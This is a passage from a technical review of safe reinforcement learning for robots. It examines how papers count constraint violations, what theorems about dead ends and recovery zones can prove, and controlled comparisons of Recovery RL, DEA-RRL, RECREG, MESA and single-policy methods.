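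Thananjeyan and colleagues also report the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was in control. With a directly trained recovery policy, this share was about 95% on Object Extraction, where the critic usually detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. It was zero on the surgical robot, where the critic missed the danger. The share doesn't fully separate the two kinds of failure, because a violation still counts against the recovery policy when the critic detects the danger too late.

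### Violations outside the count

Published counts usually start when the task policy begins practising, so they may leave out many earlier violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues report that Recovery RL never violated the constraint on Navigation 2 during practice. If each of the 778 violating transitions in its offline data counted as a collision, a run with 400 successes and no further violations would have a success-to-violation ratio, with one added to each count, of about 0.5 instead of 401.

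Counting the staged collisions would not affect the comparison with methods that use a safety critic, since they all received the same recordings. It would affect the comparison with the unconstrained method and the fixed reward penalty, which did not use them. But a staged collision often does less damage than an accidental one, because a person can choose the speed, pad the obstacle and stand by to switch the robot off.

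Training the recovery policy can cause far more violations than the training that follows. Daneshmand and colleagues published both counts, which is unusual. The table gives average falls per training run, with falls from training the recovery policy in a separate column.

| Simulated robot | PPO alone | SafeExplorer | Training the recovery policy | Reduction, practice only | Reduction, all falls |
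|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The HalfCheetah figure for the recovery policy is the least certain, because the researchers no longer have the exact rule that ended those episodes. They also used a recovery policy saved partway through its training. Including the falls after that point would lower the three reductions to factors of 18.2, 1.7 and 2.6.

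Which column is fairer depends on how many training runs share the recovery policy. If 40 runs share it, as in the original study, only a fortieth of the policy's falls count toward each run, and the reductions are again about 200, 29 and 18 times. The last column is fairer for someone who trains a single robot for a single task.

Setting the thresholds can require failures too. Shithil and Liu trained a real arm to plug in a USB connector and counted an average of 15 unsafe events per three-hour session, compared with 35 for a system with the same recovery policy but no uncertainty estimate. The 15 excludes the 50 failed attempts they used to set the thresholds before practice began, and the further failures they used to train the critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method on each task to maximise the success-to-violation ratio, and their totals leave out violations from the tuning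 runs.

None of these counts reflects how severe a violation is. In Object Extraction, a block that tilts by 15 degrees and one that crashes to the floor each count as one violation. In a second version of the task, hitting a moving arm also counts as one. Shithil and Liu's simulated nut task has a single category for dropping the nut, pushing it out of reach and jamming it on the peg. Separate totals for each kind of failure would let readers decide how much weight to give each.

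### Rare events and few runs

Training runs with identical settings can have very different violation counts because the network's starting values and the agent's random actions differ. Researchers therefore repeat each experiment with several random seeds, the numbers that determine this randomness. Thananjeyan and colleagues used ten seeds in simulation but only three runs per method on the surgical robot. Shithil and Liu used five seeds in simulation and three sessions on the real arm.

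Daneshmand and colleagues adapted Recovery RL to PPO and ran it on HalfCheetah, where it averaged 1,298 falls with a standard deviation of 2,492. If violations were independent and happened at a steady rate, the standard deviation would be about the square root of the average, or 36 falls. Falls within a run are not independent, since a policy that has learned a bad gait keeps falling. A separate batch of ten runs with the same settings averaged 2,852 falls, so a twofold difference between two methods could easily be due to chance.

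For falls-to-success, Daneshmand and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. They estimate its uncertainty by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws runs at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average. Bootstrapping also gives an interval of 148- to 491-fold for their 255-fold reduction on HalfCheetah, and 18- to 25-fold for the reduction on Go1. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to one unusual run, but in a safety experiment that run may be the one that breaks the robot, so papers should report the worst run alongside the average.

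Error bars also differ between papers. Thananjeyan and colleagues show the standard error for their simulation results, while Shithil and Liu show the standard deviation. With ten runs, the standard error is about a third of the standard deviation, so the same results look more consistent when the error bars show the standard error.

A count of zero violations still needs an error bar. If a finished policy completes 500 independent episodes without a violation, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% per episode, at 95% confidence. With 50 episodes, the upper limit is about 6%. The calculation doesn't apply directly to violations during training, because the policy and its risk keep changing.

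### What a comparable report should state

- The exact event that counts as a violation, whether it ends the episode, and separate totals for failures of different severity.
- The length of training in both steps and episodes, with the raw numbers of successes and violations alongside any ratio.
- The violations that happened before practice, including those in the recordings, in the training of the recovery policy, and in tuning.
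- The reward over all episodes, including those that ended in a violation, and the number of runs that never reached the performance bar.
- The share of steps under the recovery policy's control, the number of takeovers, and how many of them failed.
- The result of every run, or at least the number of runs, the worst one, and the type of error bar.

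## What can be proved about recovery zones and dead ends

A proof covers every run that meets its assumptions, while violation counts describe only the runs that researchers made. For recovery zones, the main thing to prove is that the recovery policy takes over while it can still prevent the violation.

### Dead ends

A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at no more than 5 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. If it is 8 m from a parked lorry, then even with full braking it will hit the lorry about 1.1 seconds later, at about 4.5 m/s. The car is in a dead end, a state that is not yet a violation but from which every policy leads to one. If the gap is 12 m, the car is in a safe state even if the driver does not intend to brake, because full braking would still stop it in time.

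Whether a state is a dead end depends on what the system can do, not on what the current policy would do. An ideal recovery zone would contain exactly the actions that lead into dead ends. A larger zone would restrict exploration unnecessarily, and a smaller one would let the agent enter some dead ends before the recovery policy takes over.

Researchers in automated planning, where the program knows the probabilities of its actions' outcomes, had already studied dead ends. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as a state from which no policy can reach the goal. A robot stuck harmlessly in a ditch is in a dead end by this definition, but work on recovery policies counts a state as a dead end only if it leads to a violation.

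Kolobov's group also asked what a planner should do if it can't rule out dead ends. Missing a concert wastes the price of the ticket, so the planner can add that price to its other costs. Dying on Everest arguably deserves an infinite penalty, but then every policy has an infinite expected cost and the planner can't compare them. It should instead maximise the probability of reaching the goal, then minimise the other costs among the policies that achieve that probability. A finite penalty gives the same answer if it is high enough. The fixed penalty λ in reinforcement learning relies on the same idea.

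A learning agent also gets no signal when it enters a dead end. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the environment signals the final failure but not the dead end, which the agent may have entered long before. If many dead ends lie between the start and a distant reward, an agent that explores at random rarely reaches the reward. Fatemi and colleagues called this the bridge effect.

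As a remedy, Fatemi and colleagues propose a condition called security, which limits how often the agent may try an action according to how likely the action is to lead into a dead end. If that probability is 90%, the agent may choose the action at most 10% of the time. A recovery zone is stricter, since it blocks the action every time. Fatemi and colleagues compared a random walk that obeys the security condition with standard exploration methods, including on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Fatemi later applied the idea to hospital records in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-Risk States and Treatments* (2021).

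### A threshold that separates dead ends from safe states

Zhang and colleagues proved that a critic can exactly identify dead ends if the dynamics are deterministic, every dead end leads to a violation within H steps, and the critic gives the correct risk of taking an action and then following the best possible recovery policy. They call their system DEA-RRL, for dead-ends avoidance and recovery.

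Their scoring differs slightly from Recovery RL's. An action that causes a violation immediately scores 1 instead of γ_risk, and one that leads to a violation k steps later scores γ_risk^k. The proof has four steps.

1. If an action leads into a dead end, a violation follows at most H steps later, whatever the agent does. The action scores at least γ_risk^H.
2. From a safe state, at least one action leads to another safe state. Otherwise every action would lead to a violation or a dead end, and the state would itself be a dead end.
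3. The best recovery policy can therefore move from safe state to safe state forever. Any action that leads to a safe state scores exactly 0.
4. No action scores between 0 and γ_risk^H. If the task policy acts only when its proposal scores below γ_risk^H, and the recovery policy acts otherwise, an agent that starts in a safe state never enters a dead end.

Suppose the car's top speed is 10 m/s and the agent acts every 0.1 seconds. Full braking stops the car within 2 seconds, so if it is going to hit the lorry, it does so within 20 steps. Weaker braking only makes the collision happen sooner. H is therefore 20, and with γ_risk = 0.9 the threshold is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

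Suppose the car is now travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 10.5 m. If the task policy proposes holding that speed for one step, the gap shrinks to 9.5 m, which is too short to stop in. Even with full braking from there, the car collides 16 steps later. The proposal scores 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19, and the recovery policy takes over. If it brakes fully, the car slows to 9.5 m/s with a gap of about 9.5 m and needs only 9 m to stop, so braking scores 0.

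The highest threshold that works is γ_risk^H. Any lower positive threshold also separates the two groups, since safe actions score exactly 0, but a high threshold leaves room for errors in the critic. That room depends heavily on γ_risk. With the 0.65 that Thananjeyan and colleagues used on Navigation 2, the car's threshold would be 0.65²⁰, or about 0.0002, which a neural network is unlikely to distinguish reliably from 0. Shorter time steps cause the same problem. If the agent acted every 0.02 seconds, H would be 100, and γ_risk would have to rise to about 0.98 to keep the threshold at 0.12.

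When the dynamics are random, the scores are no longer cleanly separated. Suppose an action has a 30% chance of leading into a dead end, with a collision 16 steps later. It scores 0.3 × 0.19, or about 0.06, so the task policy may take it. Zhang and colleagues state that the theorem ignores such uncertainty, and they also limit the result to deterministic settings in their conference poster.

### Which policy the critic should assume

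At the same threshold, a critic that scores risk under the best recovery policy never gives a larger recovery zone than one that scores it under the task policy. Zhang and colleagues prove this by noting that no policy has a lower risk than the best recovery policy, so an action's score under that policy can't exceed its score under the task policy. An action that scores below the threshold under the task policy therefore also scores below it under the best recovery policy.

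Recovery RL's own critic, which assumes the composite policy, gives scores between those of the task-policy and best-recovery critics, as long as the recovery policy never picks an action with a higher score than the one it replaces. Under the theorem's conditions, the composite and best-recovery critics can give identical zones. If the recovery policy is perfect and the threshold is γ_risk^H, the composite policy never leaves the safe states, so its risk there is also 0. The proof therefore shows that the best-recovery critic has an advantage over a critic that assumes the task policy, but not over Recovery RL as Thananjeyan and colleagues defined it. In practice, the composite and best-recovery critics can still differ, particularly during pretraining.

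In random environments, the best-recovery critic can let risk build up over many steps. It assumes that the recovery policy will take every action after the current one, so it ignores the risks that the task policy will take later. Suppose that at every step the task policy proposes an action with a 1% chance of a crash, and the threshold is 2%. The best-recovery critic allows them all, and after 100 steps the chance of a crash is 63%. An undiscounted composite critic adds the later risks to the score of the first action, so it can't allow them all.

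### What the experiments with DEA-RRL found

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested DEA-RRL on five Safety Gym tasks, ending every episode at the first violation. The table compares DEA-RRL with Recovery RL and with Soft Actor-Critic, which had no safety mechanism. The reward is the average over 500 test episodes after training.

| Task | Training violations: Soft Actor-Critic | Recovery RL | DEA-RRL | Reward: Soft Actor-Critic | Recovery RL | DEA-RRL |
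|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 1,642 | 311 | 119 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| DynamicEnv | 3,330 | 92 | 86 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 20.8 |
| PointGoal1 | 12,375 | 408 | 236 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 14.1 |
| CarGoal1 | 14,850 | 1,006 | 786 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 15.4 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 31,450 | 546 | 706 | 17.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

DEA-RRL and Recovery RL differ most in reward. On PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, the robot trained with Recovery RL barely learned the task, and its recovery policy was in control far more often than DEA-RRL's. On DoggoGoal1, where the robot has four legs, DEA-RRL had more violations than Recovery RL and no more reward. DEA-RRL's finished policy had violations in 9.1% of test episodes on CarGoal1, against 4.3% for Recovery RL, and in 4.8% on DoggoGoal1, against 22% for Recovery RL.

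DEA-RRL differs from Recovery RL in more than the critic's assumption. It also handles unrecorded actions differently and keeps both networks fixed during practice. Recovery RL became much less cautious when Zhang and colleagues gave it a critic that assumes the recovery policy but left the rest of its pretraining alone. It still intervened often and earned little reward, which they attribute to errors on unrecorded actions. The change of assumption therefore accounts for only part of the improvement.

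The experiments also did not test the threshold formula. The researchers adjusted each method's threshold until the methods were about equally safe, and they used 0.7 in one set of comparisons. With γ_risk = 0.9, a threshold of 0.7 would detect only dead ends that lead to a violation within three steps.

DEA-RRL's recovery policy doesn't depend on the task policy, so Zhang and colleagues could attach it and its critic to task policies trained without any safety mechanism. Doing so cut the violations of a Soft Actor-Critic policy on PointGoal1 from 75% of test episodes to none in 500, and its reward fell from 12.6 to 10.6. On CarGoal1, the violation rate fell from 73% to 2.8%, but the reward halved, which is more than the slight loss the paper describes. With Recovery RL's critic and recovery policy instead, the CarGoal1 reward fell to 0.1.

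### Dividing a risk budget between steps

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) dealt with the accumulation of small risks by giving each step its own threshold. The designer chooses a total risk ε for the episode and thresholds ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … that sum to no more than ε. At step t, the agent takes the task policy's action only if the probability of ever violating, after taking that action and following the recovery policy from then on, is below ε_t. This probability is not discounted, so a distant violation counts as much as an immediate one.

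The designer can split the total evenly. With ε = 5% and 400 steps, each step gets 0.0125%. For episodes with no fixed end, the paper suggests ε_t = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²). These values sum to ε, but the first step gets 61% of the budget and the hundredth about 0.006%, so the task policy can soon take almost no risk.

RECREG also handles safety rules that depend on what happened earlier. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, one rule requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Goodall and Belardinelli add a small state machine that tracks progress towards breaking the rule, so the game state and machine state together contain all the information the critic needs.

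Their central theorem bounds the total probability of a violation by ε if the recovery policy's risk from the starting state is below ε and the thresholds add up to at most ε. To prove this, they consider the last step on which the task policy acted. The recovery policy chooses every action after that step, and the check has already limited the remaining risk to that step's threshold, ε_t. They then add the thresholds of the earlier steps.

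The written proof leaves out the risk that the recovery policy takes before the task policy's first action. Suppose every action in the starting state has a 4% chance of causing an immediate violation, and all later danger is avoidable. With ε = 5%, the starting state meets the theorem's condition, but the first step's threshold is only 0.0125%, so the recovery policy acts and takes the 4% risk. The task policy can then take risks up to the remaining thresholds, which brings the total to nearly 9%. The bound holds if it adds the recovery policy's risk from the start to the sum of the thresholds. If the recovery policy is perfectly safe from the start, the theorem is correct as stated.

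#### Three levels of knowledge

How the system checks an action depends on what it knows about the environment.

- **Known dynamics.** The system has the transition probabilities and computes the safest policy and its risks in advance. The guarantee applies from the first step of training.
- **Estimated dynamics.** The system counts how often each action leads to each next state and computes the risk from these frequencies. The guarantee applies, with high probability, once it has enough data.
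- **No model.** The system learns the risk directly from experience, as a safety critic does. The guarantee applies only in the limit, after the agent has tried every action in every state infinitely often.

All three assume, much as Zhang does, that there is some number of steps H* such that any action too risky over the whole future is already too risky within H* steps. Goodall and Belardinelli give the examples of a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance and a submarine that runs out of oxygen.

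For estimated dynamics, the number of visits needed to each pair of state and action grows in proportion to

(H*/ε′)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε′ is the tolerated error in the risk, and δ is the probability that the estimate fails. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of visits.

The required number of visits is large even for a small problem. In the paper's Bridge Crossing task, an agent crosses a 20-by-20 grid with lava in it, and the environment replaces its move with a random one 4% of the time. There are 400 states and five actions, and H* is 4. With the paper's settings of ε′ = 0.0005 and a failure probability of 0.0001 per step, the formula in the proof gives about 38 billion visits to each of the 2,000 state-action pairs. This worst-case figure assumes that a move can end in any square of the grid. A real move has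 at most five outcomes, which reduces the figure to between two and three billion.

The pairs also include stepping into the lava from the squares beside it. An agent that must gather this data itself will therefore violate the constraint many times before the guarantee applies, unless it can collect the data in a simulator.

#### Results on small problems

Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on environments small enough to store all the values in tables, with ten training runs per method. Each cell below gives the share of episodes without a violation, then the average reward.

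| Task | Target | Known dynamics | Estimated dynamics | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 96% | 95.1%, −21.4 | 98.5%, −22.9 | 96.1%, −21.7 |
| Bridge Crossing | 95% | 100%, 1.00 | 99.8%, 1.00 | 99.8%, 1.00 |
| Colour Bomb V2, third rule | 99% | 99.7%, 26.3 | 99.6%, 23.2 | 97.9%, 26.5 |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 99.7%, 1.00 | 98.4%, 0.06 | 89.4%, 0.91 |

In Mini Pacman, which has 8,124 states, the agent's performance depended on its knowledge of the dynamics. With known dynamics, it collected the food in nearly every episode and almost never met the ghost. With estimated dynamics, it was nearly as safe but hardly ever collected the food. With no model, it usually collected the food but met the ghost in about 10% of episodes, ten times the permitted rate. Goodall and Belardinelli say that RECREG met its targets in almost all cases and missed mainly in larger environments. Whether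 that is accurate depends on the target for Colour Bomb V2, which their paper gives as 99% in the results and 97.5% in the description of the environment.

The researchers consider the even split too cautious and did not use it in these runs. They recommend starting with the whole budget and subtracting only each step's immediate risk. The thresholds then start near ε and no longer add up to ε, so the theorem does not cover this rule.

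The researchers report that Recovery RL was too conservative on these tasks, but this is weak evidence about the method. They give numerical results for seven other methods but show Recovery RL's scores only in bar charts. Also, on most tasks its threshold was roughly the even split that they consider too cautious for RECREG. On Bridge Crossing the threshold was 0.0125%, while the probability of randomly slipping into lava from the next square is about 1%, so an accurate critic would reject any step taken beside lava.

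The small threshold would make sense for a critic that ignores the task policy's later risks. A composite critic already includes those risks, so it doesn't need an even split. Goodall and Belardinelli describe Recovery RL's critic as assuming the composite policy in one place and the task policy in another, so it's unclear which version they ran. Their argument that the recovery zone can be larger than necessary is sound, but these results don't show how much difference that makes.

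RECREG also differs in how the task policy learns from rejected actions, which it gives a value of zero.

### Where the assumptions fail for neural networks

The convergence proof for RECREG requires the agent to visit every state-action pair repeatedly. A robot with continuous joint angles never returns to exactly the same state, and the proof does not account for errors from generalising between similar states.

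DEA-RRL's theorem has the same gap. In the car example, the critic must distinguish a score of 0 from one of 0.12. If the threshold is halfway between them, errors smaller than 0.06 do no harm, but a larger underestimate can let the car into a dead end. The recovery policy makes this worse because it tends to choose actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

The best recovery policy is also unavailable, and the learned one may perform worse than the critic's estimates imply. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and the critic's estimates are based on braking at 5 m/s², which would stop the car in 10 m. If the recovery policy brakes at only 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m. The critic would then classify gaps between 10 and 12.5 m as safe, although this recovery policy can't avoid a crash in them.

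Choosing H takes knowledge that the agent often lacks. H follows from the top speed and the brakes in the car example, but the designer of a gripper that works among blocks has to guess how long a block can wobble before it falls. If the car's designer had guessed 10 steps instead of 20, the threshold would have been 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the car with the 10.5 m gap would have entered the dead end with a score of 0.19.

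Goodall and Belardinelli extended RECREG to neural networks by learning a world model and simulating 512 possible futures before each action. Their tabular results carry over only if that model is accurate enough, which they do not prove for the learned networks. They also set the threshold to 1% at every step, which adds up to 10 over a Safety Gym episode of 1,000 steps, so the theorem gives no limit on the total risk. On PointGoal1, the method still had a violation rate of only 0.005, compared with 0.056 for the same learning algorithm without constraints, but it lowered the reward from 22.2 to 17.3. An earlier shielding method by the same researchers performed about as well.

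Recovery RL has no theorem of its own. Thananjeyan and colleagues write that "it is easy to see" that the agent will avoid dangerous regions if the critic is correct and the recovery policy's actions reduce the estimated risk. They add, without proof, that Recovery RL would have theoretical properties similar to those that Fisac and colleagues proved for a control method, given the same extra assumptions. Those assumptions include known dynamics, which Recovery RL was designed not to need.

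Even as an informal argument, the second condition is too weak. A recovery action can reduce the risk from 0.9 to 0.8 and still leave a violation very likely. The recovery policy has to bring the risk down far enough before the violation happens, which is impossible from a dead end. On Object Extraction, the recovery policy usually took over but failed to prevent the violation. In some of these cases, the gripper may already have been in a dead end when the policy took over.

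## Controlled experiments on navigation and manipulation

No theorem supports Recovery RL, so the evidence for it is experimental. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested it on six simulated tasks and a real surgical robot, mostly against methods that train a single policy both to earn reward and to stay safe. They asked whether a separate recovery policy handles the conflict between those two goals better, and whether recordings of safety violations help.

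### The tasks and their recordings

| Task | What the agent must do | Recorded transitions | Violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Move a dot to a goal without hitting obstacles | 8,000 | 455 (5.7%) |
| Navigation 2 | The same, with other obstacles | 8,000 | 778 (9.7%) |
| Maze | Cross from the left column to the right without touching a wall | 10,000 | 1,163 (11.6%) |
| Image Maze | Cross a shorter maze, seeing only images | 20,000 | 3,466 (17.3%) |
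| Object Extraction | Lift a red block without toppling any block | 20,000 | 363 (1.8%) |
| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | The same, while avoiding an arm that swings in and out | 20,000 | 896 (4.5%) |
| Surgical robot | Steer the tip to a target past obstacles, seeing only images | 6,000 | 649 (10.8%) |

In the block tasks, the reward is −1 at every step until the gripper lifts the red block, so the agent can't tell from the reward in early attempts whether it is getting closer to lifting it. Every method therefore started with the same 1,000 transitions from successful lifts.

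The surgical robot moves its arms with cables, which makes its movements imprecise. It had to move its tip from either of two starting points to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The policies received only overhead colour images, shrunk to 48 by 64 pixels. In another experiment on the same robot, an invisible forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace replaced the physical obstacles, and the critic trained on 10,000 recorded transitions.

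### The rival methods and how they were tuned

All six methods compared with Recovery RL used Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm that trains Recovery RL's task policy. One had no mechanism for avoiding violations, one subtracted a fixed penalty λ for each violation, and a third used a Lagrange multiplier. Srinivasan and colleagues' method combined a Lagrange multiplier with a filter on risky actions. Risk Sensitive Policy Optimization steadily lowered the weight on risk to zero, so the agent concentrated on safety first and reward later. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization subtracted a multiple of the critic's risk estimate from the reward at every step, so the agent was penalized for approaching an obstacle as well as for hitting it.

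Four of these comparison methods used a safety critic trained on the same recordings as Recovery RL's. They differ from Recovery RL mainly in how they use the risk estimate. They build it into the training of one policy, while Recovery RL uses it to decide when a second policy takes over. Using the same recordings is the best feature of the experimental design, because it separates the effect of the second policy from the effect of the recordings. The unconstrained method and the fixed-penalty method had no access to the recordings, so comparing Recovery RL with them mixes the two effects.

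The tuning is less even-handed. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose the risk discount γ_risk and the threshold ε that suited Recovery RL, then used the same values for the other methods so that every method would train the same critic. They then tuned λ on each task for the Lagrangian method, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization and the fixed penalty. Srinivasan's method used the Lagrangian's λ, and Risk Sensitive Policy Optimization started from twice that value. But they did not look for a discount or threshold that suited the other methods. The best ε for Recovery RL need not be the best for a Lagrangian method, because in Recovery RL it is the point at which another policy takes control, while in a Lagrangian method it is the level of risk that the multiplier pushes the policy towards.

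On Object Extraction, the comparison methods used the same settings as the version of Recovery RL with a directly trained recovery policy, γ_risk = 0.75 and ε = 0.25, which give four steps' warning of a violation that is certain to happen. The version that plans its recovery with a learned model used γ_risk = 0.85 and ε = 0.35, which give six steps' warning, and it did much better than the directly trained version. Some of its lead over the comparison methods may therefore come from its settings. In the moving-obstacle task, the comparison methods and the planning version used the same settings.

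Every method was tuned for the highest ratio of successes to violations, which is also the paper's main result. The published scores therefore show each method's best performance on that measure, on the tasks used for tuning. Tuning for a different goal, such as the most successes with at most five collisions, might change every method's settings and the ranking.

### What the headline gains measure

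Thananjeyan and colleagues report that Recovery RL's success-to-violation ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the robot. The ratio adds 1 to each count, so if two methods succeed equally often, a 20-fold gain could mean 0 violations versus 19, or 9 versus 199.

The rivals often completed about as many tasks as Recovery RL but with many more violations, so most of Recovery RL's advantage probably comes from safety. Both versions of Recovery RL had clearly higher ratios of successes to violations than every rival on the four navigation tasks, but only the planning version did on the two block tasks. On Object Extraction, the planning version succeeded more often than any rival and had the fewest violations. This is the strongest single result in the paper because it doesn't depend on how one weighs successes against violations.

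On some tasks, another method had fewer constraint violations than Recovery RL but also succeeded less often. In the moving-obstacle task, Recovery RL succeeded less often than the next best method. This was also the only simulated task on which it didn't reach good solutions faster than the other methods. The smaller advantage here is worrying because obstacles that move on their own are common outside the laboratory.

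The robot trial is much weaker evidence than the simulations. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran each method three times, compared with ten in simulation, and compared Recovery RL with only two other methods, the unconstrained learner and the Lagrangian method. They left out the fixed penalty, which they had found surprisingly effective in simulation. The unconstrained learner never made progress from the harder of the two starting points. The threefold gain is therefore over the better of two methods, one of which had no safety mechanism. Recovery RL also had more successes and fewer violations than both on the task with the invisible zone.

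On their project page, Thananjeyan and colleagues still give larger gains than in the paper, 2 to 80 times in simulation and 12 times on the robot. The page's summary refers to the reaching task with the invisible zone, while the paper's refers to obstacle avoidance. This may explain why the robot figures differ, but it doesn't explain the difference in the simulated ones. The paper's lower figures are safer to cite.

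### Removing parts of the method

Thananjeyan and colleagues removed parts of Recovery RL one at a time on Object Extraction to see which ones matter. The method did much worse without pretraining on the recordings, but they removed pretraining for the critic and the recovery policy together, so the test can't show which was more important. Freezing both networks after pretraining did far less harm. The method also failed almost completely when the task policy trained on the actions the robot executed instead of the ones the policy had proposed.

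Recovery RL did about as well with 1,000 recorded transitions as with 20,000, and got clearly worse only with fewer than 1,000. If those 1,000 were a random sample of the larger set, only about 18 of them were violations. This is encouraging for hardware, where violations can cause damage, but the result comes from one simulated task in which the ways to fail are fairly similar.

The last test varied the hyperparameters. With γ_risk fixed, the planning version kept violations low and successes high over a range of thresholds ε. The Lagrangian method, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization and the fixed penalty were all more sensitive to λ than the planning version was to ε. λ is also hard to choose because it has no natural scale. The Lagrangian method's best starting value was 10 on Image Maze and 5,000 on Navigation 1. The threshold lies between 0 and 1, so an engineer can at least guess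 a sensible value. But the comparison covers a single task, and the depth of the recovery zone also depends on γ_risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues limit their claim to the values of γ_risk that they tried.

### When the robot changes after the recordings

In all these experiments, the recordings came from the environment where the agent later practised. A worn joint or a weak battery would break that match, because different actions would then lead to the same unsafe states. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna et al., 2021), which shares Thananjeyan and several other authors with the Recovery RL paper, addresses this problem.

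The method uses meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new situations. The recordings come from several versions of an environment, such as a simulated runner with a different joint disabled in each. For each version, the algorithm makes a trial update to the critic and measures the updated critic's error. It then adjusts the critic's starting weights to reduce that error across all versions. For a new version, the critic then needs only a few updates on a small dataset. The recovery policy also trains on that dataset, and Recovery RL then runs as usual.

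Luo and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks with five random seeds. In the navigation tasks, the agent got 20 to 25 sets of 10,000 transitions from other versions of the task, but only about 100 transitions from the new version of Navigation 1, 15 of which violated constraints, and about 200 from the new version of Navigation 2. They compared their method with Recovery RL trained only on the small dataset from the new version, and with a critic trained on all the data pooled together.

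The method cut violations by up to half with about the same task performance. The benefit was largest for both legged robots with disabled joints. In the navigation tasks, the pooled critic was nearly as good. Luo and colleagues suggest that safe behaviour there hardly depends on how the dot responds to a push, so pooling the data does little harm. A rival method that plans with a learned model did best on Navigation 1 but made little progress on Navigation 2. For the two-legged runner, Luo and colleagues could cut the new recordings from 40,000 to 10,000 transitions, about ten episodes, before performance fell noticeably.

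None of the five tasks involves manipulating objects. The method needs many violations in the other versions of the environment. For the four-legged Ant, the three training sets averaged about 113,000 violating transitions each. A simulator can easily generate that many, and a company with accident logs from older robots might have similar data, but an engineer with a single new robot would not.

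### The case for a single policy

A single policy trained for both safety and reward can learn to avoid danger without a second policy interrupting it. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that recovery policies tend to be too cautious, and that two policies with conflicting aims can leave the agent stuck at the edge of the safe region.

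They also tested the argument by reimplementing Recovery RL and several competing methods in their own toolkit, SafeRL-Kit, on the same standard algorithm, and running them on six simulated tasks with five random seeds. Two of the tasks resemble Thananjeyan's. In one, a point robot drives to a goal while avoiding hazards. In the other, a robot arm pushes a green cube to a target without hitting a red one. The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation, both over all of training and for the finished policy. Feasible Actor-Critic is a Lagrangian method that learns a separate multiplier for each state.

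| Method | Navigation: reward | Training | Finished | Arm pushing: reward | Training | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 13.65 | 12.80% | 5.41% | 0.16 | 12.35% | 12.56% |
| Recovery RL | 12.24 | 6.40% | 4.06% | 0.89 | 6.17% | 0.66% |
| Lagrangian | 12.28 | 4.31% | 2.47% | 0.77 | 10.37% | 6.28% |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 9.66 | 3.97% | 1.84% | 0.92 | 4.28% | 3.48% |

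In navigation, the Lagrangian method earned the same reward as Recovery RL with about a third fewer violations during training. In arm pushing, Recovery RL beat the Lagrangian method on every measure. The paper prints the same figure, 6.28 ± 4.44, for the Lagrangian method and another method on this task, so one of them may be a misprint. Recovery RL had a higher violation rate during training than the Lagrangian method on five of the six tasks, and a higher rate than Feasible Actor-Critic on all six. Zhang's group attributed this to errors in Recovery RL's risk estimates.

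These results contradict Thananjeyan's, and the settings probably explain part of the difference. Zhang's group used a risk threshold of 0.1 on every task, which by their own calculation covers violations at least 100 steps ahead. Thananjeyan and colleagues had tuned the directly trained version of Recovery RL to intervene only two to six steps before an otherwise certain violation. The SafeRL-Kit comparison is a fair test of Recovery RL without tuning for each task, and Recovery RL did poorly in navigation. The comparison provides little evidence about how a tuned version would perform.

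Zhang's group got their best results by combining joint training with a correction at run time. Their method trains one policy with a penalty on estimated risk, then adjusts each proposed action slightly towards lower risk before the agent executes it. In arm pushing, it had violations on 1.56% of training steps and earned a higher reward than any other method. On a task with a speed limit, the finished policy broke the limit on 5% of steps with the penalty alone, 39% with the correction alone, and 0.6% with both. A small correction can't make up for a policy that consistently chooses actions that are much too fast. A recovery policy doesn't have quite the same weakness, because it replaces the action completely, but the result suggests that any override would be more effective with a task policy that takes some account of safety.

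#### A penalty that needs no tuning

Thananjeyan's group had to tune the fixed penalty separately for every task. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, found a way to calculate it. They assume that every dead end leads to a violation within H* steps. An action that leads to a violation earns at most the maximum reward r_max for those steps, and then −C at every step forever. A safe action earns at least the minimum reward r_min forever. The safe action is therefore always better if

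C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, the per-step penalty C has to be greater than about 1.21. At that minimum, the agent receives −1.21 at every step after a violation, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 121. The algorithm recalculates C as new rewards come in. It also learns a model of the environment and trains on simulated rollouts of up to ten steps, so many of the violations it learns from are simulated.

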